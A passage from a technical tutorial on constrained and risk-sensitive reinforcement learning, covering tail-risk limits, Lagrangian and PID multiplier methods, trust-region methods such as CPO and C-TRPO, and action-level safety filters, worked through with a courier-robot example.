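| Ant (running) | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d (running) | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

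In the running tasks, a robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. OQ-SAC kept the tail within 25 in every training run on three of the four running tasks, but on none of the four navigation tasks. The new components don't explain the successes, because on two running tasks the method also worked with either one removed. In single training runs, SAC-Lagrangian also kept its tail within 25 when trained with a lower average limit. A builder could therefore first try lowering the average limit and measuring the tail.

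Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail is controllable when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe and most earned a high return. On PointButton1, a navigation task, only 7% of episodes were safe and earned a high return. This is a correlation across eight tasks, and the type of task could explain it equally well.

### Judging a tail from few episodes

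A tail estimate uses only a fraction of the data. Some of the methods that Tetteh and Fleming tested adjusted the multiplier from ten episodes, so an estimate of the worst tenth would use a single episode. According to *BCPPO* (2026), noise in the training signal can grow in inverse proportion to the size of the tail.

Suppose the courier's designer checks the CVaR limit of 0.3 over 100 trips. A robot that takes the fast route on 3% of trips, the most the limit allows, will appear to break the limit in 35% of such checks. A robot that takes that route on 6% of trips will pass 14% of them.

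One shortcut is to estimate the mean and variance of the cost and assume a normal distribution. If 90 episodes in 100 have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The normal formula then gives about 63 for the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, but the true average is 100. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the normal assumption underestimated risk in its experiments too.

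### When some risk is unavoidable

Stricter limits are also more likely to be impossible to meet. If the slow route had an unavoidable near-miss on 4% of trips, the average limit of 0.3 would still be easy to meet. But the lowest possible CVaR over the worst tenth of trips would be 0.4, so no policy could meet a CVaR limit of 0.3. No policy could meet an almost-sure limit of zero either.

A designer can then ask for the policy that stays safe longest. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, argue that average costs spread the danger of one moment over a whole trajectory, although a collision takes only one step. If $H$ is the first step at which the system leaves its safe states, they maximise

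$$\kappa=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\log\Pr(H>n).$$

This measures how slowly the probability of staying safe shrinks over time. If $e^{\kappa}$ is 0.999, the system has roughly a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps, and at 0.9999 roughly 90%. The method trains an emergency controller to make this probability shrink as slowly as possible, assuming that a second controller, which pursues ordinary performance, acts in the worst way for safety. If some emergency policy can keep the system safe whatever the second controller does, the policy that training converges to never leaves the safe states. The guarantee doesn't cover exploration during training or the policy after any finite amount of training.

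## Training with a penalty weight that adjusts itself

A widely used method for training an agent to meet a chosen limit adjusts the penalty weight during training, so nobody has to guess the right value beforehand. The weight goes up while the agent exceeds the limit and down while the agent stays below it. SAC-Lagrangian, one of the methods in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, works this way, and developers also use versions of the method on language models.

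### The training loop

Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of trips and record the rewards and costs.
2. Adjust the multiplier $\lambda$.
3. Update the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, using any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The rule for the second step is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the average total cost in the batch, $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. The maximum keeps $\lambda$ from going below zero, where the agent would earn reward for near-misses.

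The rule comes from the dual problem. At any $\lambda$, the slope of the dual function $g(\lambda)$ is $d-J_C$ for the policy that is best at that $\lambda$. Step 2 therefore moves $\lambda$ downhill on $g$, towards the lowest upper bound. By strong duality, this bound equals the best feasible reward. The method is called primal-dual training because the policy is the primal variable and $\lambda$ is the dual variable.

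In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) train separate critics for reward and cost, because $\lambda$ may change quickly and a critic of the combined signal would be out of date. They also divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so that a large $\lambda$ doesn't cause huge policy updates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint, and notes that standard algorithms need only small code changes to use it.

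### The courier goes round in circles

Suppose the courier's multiplier starts at 5.55, the step size is 1, and the robot fully learns the best route for each $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ changes again. At 5.55 the fast route scores 4.45 and the slow route 4, so the robot takes the fast route and has a near-miss on every trip. The multiplier rises by 0.7 to 6.25, and from then on it repeats the same ten values:

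| $\lambda$ | 6.25 | 5.95 | 6.65 | 6.35 | 6.05 | 5.75 | 6.45 | 6.15 | 5.85 | 6.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Slow | Fast | Slow | Slow | Slow | Fast | Slow | Slow | Fast | Slow |

The robot takes the fast route in three rounds out of ten. Over the whole cycle it averages 0.3 near-misses and a reward of 5.8 per trip, the same as the best policy, but none of the ten individual policies achieves this. If the builder stops training at an arbitrary round, there is a 70% chance that the robot will always take the slow route and a 30% chance that it will have a near-miss on every trip.

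A smaller step size doesn't help here. At 0.01, $\lambda$ stays within 0.01 of 6, but the robot still switches between the two routes.

### Guarantees for the mixture and for the last policy

The usual theorems about primal-dual training apply to a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it. After enough updates, the mixture's expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best feasible reward, and its expected cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. In the courier example, picking one of the cycle's ten policies at random before each trip gives the 70–30 mix.

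Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, raise two objections. First, the method requires storing every policy from training, which takes about 40 gigabytes for a network with ten million parameters and 1,000 updates. Second, the cost guarantee holds only on average over the draw, so a single drawn policy may be far over the limit, as when the courier drew a route once and kept it.

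A developer could avoid storing the policies by averaging their occupancy measures and deriving a single policy from the average, but a neural network policy doesn't come with a table of how often it takes each action in each state.

In practice, people deploy the final policy, which the mixture guarantee doesn't cover. A last-iterate guarantee covers that policy, but proving one usually requires changing the algorithm.

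### Adding a reward for randomness

Entropy regularisation removes the courier's jump at $\lambda=6$ by adding a small reward for randomness. The robot maximises

$$J(\pi)+\omega H(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, and $\omega$ is a setting called the temperature. For every $\lambda$ there is now one best policy, which takes each route with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\omega}$, and it changes smoothly as $\lambda$ does.

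At a temperature of 0.1, $\lambda$ settles near 6.08. The slow route then scores 4 and the fast route about 3.92, so the robot takes the fast route on 30% of trips and the side route almost never. The builder can deploy this single policy. Ding and colleagues' warning against fixing the optimal multiplier no longer applies, because at 6.08 no two routes have the same score.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ still converges only if the step size is below about 0.95, because near the solution, raising $\lambda$ by 0.01 lowers the near-miss rate by about 0.021. At a step size of 1, $\lambda$ alternates between 6.03 and 6.16, and the robot takes the fast route on 43% and then 17% of trips. At a temperature of 0.01, the step size would have to be below 0.095. A higher temperature allows larger steps but reduces reward. At a temperature of 1, the robot learns the same policy as under the earlier penalty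 for departing from an equal mix of routes, and earns 5.67.

### Early methods: slow multipliers and damping

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, included the penalty in the reward and updated the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and $\lambda$ slowest. They proved that this method converges to a policy within the limit, provided that every policy where small changes can't lower the cost already meets the limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy is the best one.

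They tested the method on six simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque below 25%. The table gives torque and then reward for three of the robots.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |

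Agents trained with the adjusted weight ended close to the limit on six very different robots, though slightly over it on three. On Walker2d, the agent trained without a penalty already met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward, so the right weight was 0, but the method didn't find it.

The proof relies on updating the multiplier $\lambda$ more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. The reproduction in ICLR Blogposts gave $\lambda$ a higher learning rate than the policy and still worked, so the theorem's condition isn't always necessary in practice.

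Stooke and colleagues asked why cost and $\lambda$ so often rise and fall in waves. The courier gives the answer in two lines if its policy changes gradually. Let $x$ be the share of trips on the fast route, with the rest on the slow route. Reward minus $\lambda$ times near-misses is $4+(6-\lambda)x$, so small updates with step sizes $\zeta$ for the policy and $\eta$ for the multiplier give roughly

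$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\zeta\,(6-\lambda),\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\eta\,(x-0.3).$$

Together these equations have the same form as those for a weight on a frictionless spring. While $\lambda$ is below 6, fast trips become more common, and while $x$ is above 0.3, $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ reaches 6, $x$ peaks. When $x$ has fallen back to 0.3, $\lambda$ peaks and pushes $x$ below 0.3. The multiplier therefore lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, which is the 90-degree shift that Stooke and colleagues saw in their training curves.

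They added friction with a method from control engineering. A PID controller reacts to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta=\hat J_C-d$, $I$ is the running sum of $\Delta$ (never below 0), and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or 0 if the cost fell. Setting $K_P=K_D=0$ gives the ordinary rule with step size $K_I$. The proportional term raises $\lambda$ as soon as $x$ goes above 0.3, so the fast share starts to fall earlier and the waves die out. The derivative term can raise $\lambda$ while the cost is still under the limit but climbing.

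Under the ordinary rule, cost oscillated or overshot in most Safety Gym environments. On a task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept the return high. Raising $K_I$ to 0.1 also removed the oscillation, but $\lambda$ then swung between extremes from one update to the next and the return fell.

*CSPO* (2026) notes that the extra terms add more settings to tune. Another descendant, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), uses a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. The ordinary and PID rules are, in form, special cases of this method, which was tested only in simulation.

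In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) change how the multiplier $\lambda$ is set. For a fixed policy, the exact solution for $\lambda$ is 0 if the cost is under the limit and the largest allowed value if it is over. They replace this abrupt change with a smooth response that gives extra weight to the cost of high-reward trajectories. For example, a courier that takes the fast route on 10% of trips is within its cost limit, but its highest-reward trips are the ones with near-misses, so the penalty can start before the average cost exceeds the limit. On HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see only first-person images, their method got more reward than the human baseline while staying within the cost limit in 6 of 18 settings.

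The method still needs a strength setting, which affects the final cost. With a policy temperature of 0.1 and a trajectory-weighting temperature of 1, the courier has 0.45 near-misses per trip at a strength of 10, 0.3 at about 21, and 0.24 at 40. Yu and colleagues prove exact optimality only for the matching value, which depends on the unknown optimal multiplier. For other values, they prove bounds on the constraint violation.

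### Last-iterate results from 2026

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use a classic optimisation method whose penalty grows with the square of the violation. For a penalty strength $b$, each round looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)-\frac{b}{2}\max\Big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d+\frac{\lambda}{b}\Big)^2.$$

With $b=10$ and $\lambda=5.55$, the courier's best policy takes the fast route on 34.5% of trips, the point beyond which more fast trips would add more penalty than reward. The multiplier then rises by half of $b$ times the excess over 30%, to 5.775, and the fast share falls to 32.25%. The gap to 30% halves every round, and every policy along the way is a usable mix.

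However, the problem in each round is harder to solve. The penalty depends on the policy's average cost, so the reward for a single trip changes whenever the policy does, whereas ordinary value-function theory assumes a fixed reward. A very large $b$ also makes the problem difficult to optimise numerically.

Five months later, the same group returned to entropy regularisation in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. They started from dual descent, which nearly solves the regularised problem for each $\lambda$ before changing $\lambda$. They showed that a single policy update per round is enough if $\lambda$ moves slowly, because the policy can then stay close to the regularised optimum for the current $\lambda$. They also shrink $\lambda$ slightly at every step, which speeds up convergence but introduces a bias. With a shrinkage of 0.01 and a temperature of 0.1, the courier would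 settle at 0.36 near-misses per trip, and its builder would have to set the limit at 0.24 to get 0.3.

At the end, the algorithm fixes $\lambda$ and trains a new policy with that value, and the guarantee applies to this policy. This step is valid only because entropy regularization makes the optimal policy unique.

The next table uses Lu and colleagues' comparison. The rate is the number of policy updates needed to bring both the reward shortfall and the excess cost below $\epsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The fourth column uses this rate to show how much extra work it takes to halve the error.

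| Method | Limits | Rate | Work to halve the error | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised method | One | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 64 times | Every state is a possible start; restricted set of policies |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | Several | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 64 times | Every state is a possible start; nearly solves each round |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | Several | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 times | Nearly solves each round |
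| Lu and colleagues, one update per round | Several | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 32 times | – |
| The same, from a well-trained first policy | Several | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times | Nearly solves the first round |

Few tasks meet the condition on starting states. For example, a robot that begins every trip at its depot does not meet it. Some methods in the comparison have much faster, logarithmic rates, but these rates depend on constants that may be unbounded, or they hold only when $\epsilon$ is very small.

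All five rows cover tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every state and action. The dual descent results also assume Slater's condition, and their main theorems assume exact action values; estimation errors add an extra term. Lu and colleagues extend the fastest single-update method to log-linear policies, which compute probabilities from a fixed list of features. These features must represent the action values to within about a constant times $\epsilon^4$, which is 0.0001 times that constant for an error $\epsilon$ of 0.1.

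These theorems don't cover deep networks. The October paper's experiments used a two-armed bandit, much like the courier without its side route, and two grid worlds with 21 and 25 states. The May paper did test neural networks on Safety-Gymnasium, where its method performed about as well as Constrained Policy Optimization and an ordinary Lagrangian method. The last-iterate rates also don't limit what the agent does during training.

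Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, cover problems with continuous states and actions and several limits. They assume gradient domination, which roughly means that a policy far from the best always has a noticeable slope to follow. This is hard to check for a neural network. They also give conditions under which a builder can train with random noise and switch it off for deployment. For the courier, even the best deterministic policy would give up 1.8 of reward per trip.

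### Reading the training curves

A builder using a deep network has to rely on the curves of cost, return and $\lambda$.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and $\lambda$ move in waves, with $\lambda$ a quarter-wave behind | Nothing damps the loop | Add a proportional term, or raise the multiplier's step size moderately |
| $\lambda$ jumps between extremes from one update to the next, and the return stays low | The step size is too large for the noise in the cost estimate | Lower it, or average the cost over more episodes |
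| Cost stays far over the limit while $\lambda$ climbs steadily, then drops | The multiplier arrives late | Start $\lambda$ higher or raise its step size |
| Cost is near 0 and the return is low while $\lambda$ slowly falls | $\lambda$ overshot | Cap $\lambda$, or add a proportional term |
| Cost levels off above the limit and $\lambda$ never stops climbing | The limit is unreachable, or the agent hasn't found a way to meet it | Train an agent on cost alone to find the lowest achievable cost |
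| $\lambda$ is 0 and cost is under the limit | The limit doesn't restrict the agent | Nothing, if the agent does its task well |

Raising the step size $\eta$ reduces the oscillation. In the spring equations, when the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0, the fast share swings by $6\sqrt{\zeta/\eta}$ around 0.3, so quadrupling $\eta$ halves the swing. Noise limits how large $\eta$ can be. The near-miss rate from a batch of ten courier trips has a standard error of about 0.14, so at a step size of 10, noise alone moves $\lambda$ by about 1.4 per update.

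A multiplier that rises too slowly can cause harm if training happens on a real street. When $\lambda$ starts at 0, the fully trained courier takes the fast route for the first 858 rounds with a step size of 0.01, but for only nine rounds with a step size of 1. Starting $\lambda$ too high also takes a long time to correct, because it can fall by at most $\eta d$ per update. With a step size of 0.01, $\lambda$ needs about 4,700 rounds to fall from 20 to 6, and the courier takes the slow route throughout. The closer the limit $d$ is to 0, the longer this lasts.

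The right controller settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the best multiplier is also ten times larger, and every setting has to grow with it. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by scaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. With that change, their training curves were nearly identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

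If some oscillation remains, the last policy could come from any point in the cycle. The builder can save several late policies, test each on new episodes and choose the best one that stays within the limit. That policy needs another test on fresh episodes, since the best of several noisy results is partly due to luck.

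## Restricting each update or each action

A multiplier rises only after violations have happened. With a small step size, the courier took the fast route for hundreds of rounds before its multiplier had risen enough to make it switch. Some methods instead restrict each policy update so that the next policy's predicted cost stays within the limit. Others leave the policy unchanged and correct individual actions just before the robot carries them out.

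### How Constrained Policy Optimization works

To restrict an update, an algorithm has to predict a new policy's cost before running it. The cost difference between a new policy $\pi'$ and the current policy $\pi$ is

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $A_C^\pi$ is the cost advantage and $d^{\pi'}$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in each state. Nobody knows $d^{\pi'}$ without running the new policy. Achiam and colleagues replace it with $d^\pi$, which they can estimate from trips the agent has already made. This surrogate is accurate only if the two policies behave alike, so they also limit how far the policy can move. Let $\bar A_R(\pi)$ and $\bar A_C(\pi)$ be the average reward and cost advantages of a new policy $\pi$ over the current policy $\pi_k$, in the states that $\pi_k$ visits.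 Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\bar A_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\bar A_C(\pi)}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

$\bar D_{KL}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. The policies within $\delta$ of the current one form the trust region.

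A neural network has too many parameters to solve this exactly, so each update goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost and its reward and cost advantages.
2. Approximate the reward and the cost as linear functions of the change in parameters $\Delta$, and the divergence as a quadratic one. The problem becomes: maximise $g^\top\Delta$ subject to $c+b^\top\Delta\le 0$ and $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta$. Here $g$ and $b$ are the reward and cost gradients, $c$ is the current cost minus the limit, and $H$ is a matrix describing how quickly the policy changes with its parameters.
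3. Solve this smaller problem. With one limit there is a formula for the answer, including the multiplier, which CPO computes afresh each time.
4. If the estimated cost or divergence of the result is too high, shorten the step until both are acceptable.
5. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, ignore the reward and take the largest allowed step that lowers the cost, $\Delta=-\sqrt{2\delta/(b^\top H^{-1}b)}\;H^{-1}b$.

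Suppose the courier uses only the slow and fast routes, takes the fast one on 10% of trips, and knows its averages exactly. With $\delta=0.01$, an update can change the fast share $x$ by about $\sqrt{0.02\,x(1-x)}$. The first three updates raise the share to 14%, 19% and 25%. The fourth could raise it to 31%, but the constraint stops it at 30%, which is the best policy. If the courier instead starts at 50%, no policy in the trust region meets the constraint, so two recovery steps lower the share to 43% and then 36% before an ordinary update brings it to 30%.

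In practice the robot has to estimate its averages. If it takes the fast route on exactly 30% of trips, about 16% of batches of 100 trips will contain 25 near-misses or fewer. After such a batch, CPO estimates room for at least 0.05 more near-misses per trip and raises the fast share to 35% or more. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) attributes CPO's tendency to oscillate around the limit to noisy estimates like these. It also points out that the limit doesn't affect the update until the policy is close to it.

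Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a multiplier method on simulated robots rewarded for running in a circle wider than the safe area. A four-legged robot trained with the multiplier method looked safe until it learned to run, around update 350, when its cost spiked. CPO kept costs close to the limit throughout. To add a safety margin, the researchers also raised the cost by the predicted probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state.

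### What CPO's guarantee is worth

The surrogate uses the wrong state distribution, and Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. Three facts give the bound:

- Two policies whose average KL divergence is at most $\delta$ differ in their action probabilities by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ on average (measured by total variation distance).
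- Such a difference changes the state distribution by at most $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\delta/2}$, because one different action leads to different states later on.
- Each unit of change in the state distribution shifts the predicted cost by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

Multiplying the last two gives

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the extra term is 140, while a usual limit is 25. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so at these settings the theorem's bound holds for any policy. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma=0.995$ and the same $\delta$, with limits between 0.1 and 10. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the extra term in their setup is about 563.

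Reducing the overshoot to 1 at $\gamma=0.99$ would require a $\delta$ of about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and each update would move the policy about 140 times less. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that keeps every policy within the limit by adding a divergence penalty to the predicted cost. They didn't use it because its steps are too small when $\gamma$ is near 1.

The courier's trips last one step, so the route it chooses can't change which states come later, and the overshoot term is zero. The bound becomes loose in long tasks, where small changes in behaviour can add up. Actual overshoots are usually much smaller than the bound, so the case for CPO depends on its experimental results.

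### Projecting back onto the limit

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. The agent takes a trust region step based only on reward, then moves to the closest policy that meets the linearised limit. If the courier is at 50% fast trips, the reward step takes it to 57% and the projection brings it down to 30% in a single update, where CPO needed three.

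The projection can leave the trust region. Going from 50% to 30% uses a divergence of about 0.08, eight times the allowed $\delta$. This is harmless for the courier, whose surrogate is exact, but in longer tasks the estimates may be poor that far from the current policy. Yang and colleagues prove the same overshoot bound as CPO's when the current policy meets the limit. When it doesn't, their bound replaces $\delta$ with $\delta$ plus a term that grows with the square of the violation. With the courier's numbers, the sum is 0.01 + 0.08, which triples the overshoot term. Across four control tasks, they report on average 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods.

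Both methods need $H^{-1}$, which is expensive for a large network even when approximated. First-order methods use only gradients. FOCOPS, for example, works out what the ideal updated policy would be and then fits the network to it. *CSPO* adds a correction to an ordinary multiplier method. If $v(\theta)$ is the predicted cost minus the limit, the smallest parameter change that removes a violation, according to the gradient, is

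$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{v(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla v(\theta)\rVert^2}\,\nabla v(\theta).$$

The step is long where the cost changes slowly with the parameters and short where it changes quickly. Suppose the courier's fast share is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. From 50%, the formula moves the robot to 31%, close to the limit. From 90%, the curve is so flat that the formula overshoots to 1%. CSPO reduces this risk by correcting only a fraction of the violation and stopping an update once the policy has changed too much.

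### Switching between reward and cost

In constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), the agent estimates its cost before each update. If the cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, the agent takes a step to increase reward, and otherwise it takes a step to decrease cost. CRPO needs neither a multiplier nor a projection.

With no tolerance and the same step sizes as before, the courier's fast share rises from 10% to 31%, falls to 24%, and then keeps crossing the limit, ranging between roughly 24% and 36%. Smaller steps narrow this range. As with an oscillating multiplier, the builder should keep a policy that passed the check rather than automatically keeping the last one.

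### Penalties that depend on the distance to the limit

A penalty can also apply to the policy's average cost $J_C(\pi)$ rather than to each near-miss. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) maximises $J(\pi)+\mu\log(d-J_C(\pi))$, in which the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit $d$. The courier's best fast share is then $0.3-\mu/6$, which earns exactly $\mu$ less than the 5.8 available at the limit. At $\mu=0.3$, it takes the fast route on 25% of trips and earns 5.5, and at $\mu=0.06$, it earns 5.74.

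IPO's logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) object in *e-COP* that IPO assumes every policy during training meets the limit, which doesn't happen in practice.

P3O penalises only the amount by which $J_C(\pi)$ exceeds the limit $d$, by maximising $J(\pi)-\eta\max(0,J_C(\pi)-d)$. For any $\eta$ above 6, the courier's best policy is to make exactly 30% of trips fast. A fixed penalty on each near-miss couldn't produce this policy, because it also penalises near-misses that the limit allows. P3O still needs a weight above the optimal multiplier, which nobody knows beforehand. Agnihotri and colleagues warn that the very large weights it may require can cause large estimation errors. Their own method, for episodes of fixed length, adds a quadratic term that starts to penalise the agent before it reaches the limit, much like the augmented Lagrangian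 of Lu and colleagues.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey also start the penalty before the cost reaches the limit in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Above the limit, their penalty is $\eta$ times the excess $u=J_C-d$, as in P3O. Below it, the penalty becomes $\eta\alpha(e^{u/\alpha}-1)$, a reward for staying safe that levels off further from the limit. They state that this gives the constrained optimum whenever $\eta$ is at least the optimal multiplier. That seems too strong, since the reward for safety continues below the limit. For the courier with $\eta=10$, the best fast share is 25% at $\alpha=0.1$ and 4% at $\alpha=0.5$. The same trade-off appears in their experiments on two simulated running robots with a limit of 25, where $\alpha=0.1$ earned more reward but often broke the limit, while $\alpha=0.5$ met it best.

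### Building the limit into the trust region

C-TRPO (Milosevic et al., 2025) alters the trust region and leaves the objective unchanged. It measures the distance between policies by the KL divergence plus a term that grows steeply as the new policy's cost approaches the limit. In the ideal version, this term becomes infinite at the limit, so the trust region contains only safe policies. If the first policy is safe and the agent solves every update exactly, it never exceeds the limit. Because C-TRPO keeps the original objective, it doesn't change which policy is best, as a logarithmic penalty does.

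In the courier example, C-TRPO approaches the constraint limit more slowly than CPO because its steps get shorter as it nears the limit. Starting at 10% fast trips with $\delta=0.01$, C-TRPO reaches 24% after four updates, when CPO is already at 30%.

Real updates rely on estimated costs, so the policy can still cross the limit. When it does, the agent trains only to reduce cost until the cost is at 80% of the limit, which stops it from hovering at the boundary. Milosevic and colleagues trained ten algorithms on eight simulated tasks, with 10 million steps and five runs each. They measured cost regret, the total amount by which the policies exceeded the limit during training. The table gives the final return, then the cost regret.

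| Task | CPO | PCPO | P3O | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,824; 1,142 | 1,228; 81 | 3,020; 228 | 2,834; 105 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5,570; 117 | 4,632; 56 | 5,492; 0 | 5,513; 186 |
| RacecarCircle (navigation) | 29.8; 2,247 | 6.9; 4,060 | 0.9; 1,368 | 30.3; 1,466 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 20.4; 2,532 | 18.8; 2,674 | 5.7; 1,215 | 20.9; 2,460 |

C-TRPO had less cost regret than CPO on six of the eight tasks, although the difference on PointGoal was only 3%, and it earned about as much reward. P3O did very well on the running tasks but earned little reward on the navigation tasks. C-TRPO without the 80% rule still had less regret than CPO with it, so the new trust region accounts for part of the improvement. Adding noise to the cost estimates on another running task increased violations.

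### Correcting each action

Some limits apply at every moment. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of motor torque, where exceeding the limit once can damage a robot permanently. Limiting the average over trips doesn't prevent such damage, and neither does a policy that becomes safe only after many updates. A filter between the policy and the motors can enforce the limit from the first step, if it has a good enough model.

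The safety layer that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018 is the simplest such filter. It assumes that the next cost is roughly $c+g^\top a$, where $c$ is the current cost, $a$ is the action and the slope $g$ comes from a model fitted to earlier experience. When the policy proposes an action, the layer finds the closest one with a predicted cost of at most $d$:

$$a^*=a-\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{c+g^\top a-d}{g^\top g}\Big)\,g.$$

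Suppose the first number in an action is a robot's acceleration towards a pedestrian and the second is its steering. With slope (1, 0), a current cost of 0.2, a limit of 0.5 and a proposed action of (0.6, 0.1), the predicted cost is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, which is 0.3 too high. The layer subtracts 0.3 from the acceleration, so the robot carries out (0.3, 0.1). The steering stays the same because it doesn't affect this cost. PCPO's projection uses the same arithmetic on the policy's parameters.

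If the true slope were 1.5 instead of 1, the corrected action would lead to a cost of 0.65 and break the limit. With several limits, there may be no action that satisfies them all. For instance, a vehicle close behind might require an acceleration of at least 0.4 while the pedestrian requires at most 0.3.

The layer also looks only one step ahead, which may be too late to brake.

### Barrier functions and shields

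A control barrier function takes momentum into account. It is a function $h$ of the state that is at least 0 in the states the designer accepts. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\kappa\le 1.$$

If $h$ starts at or above 0, it stays there. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a pedestrian, the robot controls its speed directly, and $\kappa$ is 0.2. From 2 metres away, the robot can move at most 0.4 metres closer in the next step, then 0.32 metres, and so on, without ever reaching the pedestrian.

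A robot with momentum needs a different $h$, such as the distance minus the stopping distance. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and can slow by 1 metre per second each second needs 2 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 2 metres away, $h$ is 0 and the robot has to brake now. The designer has to know the robot's dynamics and find an $h$ for which some allowed action always exists. If rain halves the braking power, the robot needs 4 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian despite obeying the filter. Kushwaha and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2019) that combined such functions with reinforcement learning to enforce motor limits during training.

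A shield does a similar job for problems with discrete states. The designer lists the states each action could lead to, but doesn't need their probabilities. An algorithm starts with the set of all states that aren't unsafe and repeatedly removes any state where every action could lead outside the set, until nothing changes. From any remaining state, at least one action is certain to keep the agent in the set. While the agent runs, the shield allows these actions and replaces any other action with one of them.

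Suppose the courier may have at most three near-misses in a day of ten trips, and its state includes how many it has had. The shield allows any route until the third near-miss and then only the slow one, because the side route could cause a fourth. Even a courier that has learned only to maximise reward, and so always tries to take the fast route, makes three fast trips and seven slow ones. Its average reward is 5.8 per trip from the first day.

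### What each method needs and how it fails

| Method | Guarantee | What it needs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO and PCPO | Bounded overshoot after each update, but the bound is usually far too loose | Cost estimates for the current policy | No feasible step, or cost that swings around the limit |
| CRPO | None for the last policy unless it passed the check | A cost estimate before every update | Cost that keeps crossing the limit |
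| IPO | Stays within the limit if it starts there and its estimates are exact | A safe first policy | Lost reward, and no defined objective after a violation |
| P3O | Same best policy as the constrained problem if the weight is high enough | A weight above the optimal multiplier | Violations if the weight is too low, unstable training if it is too high |
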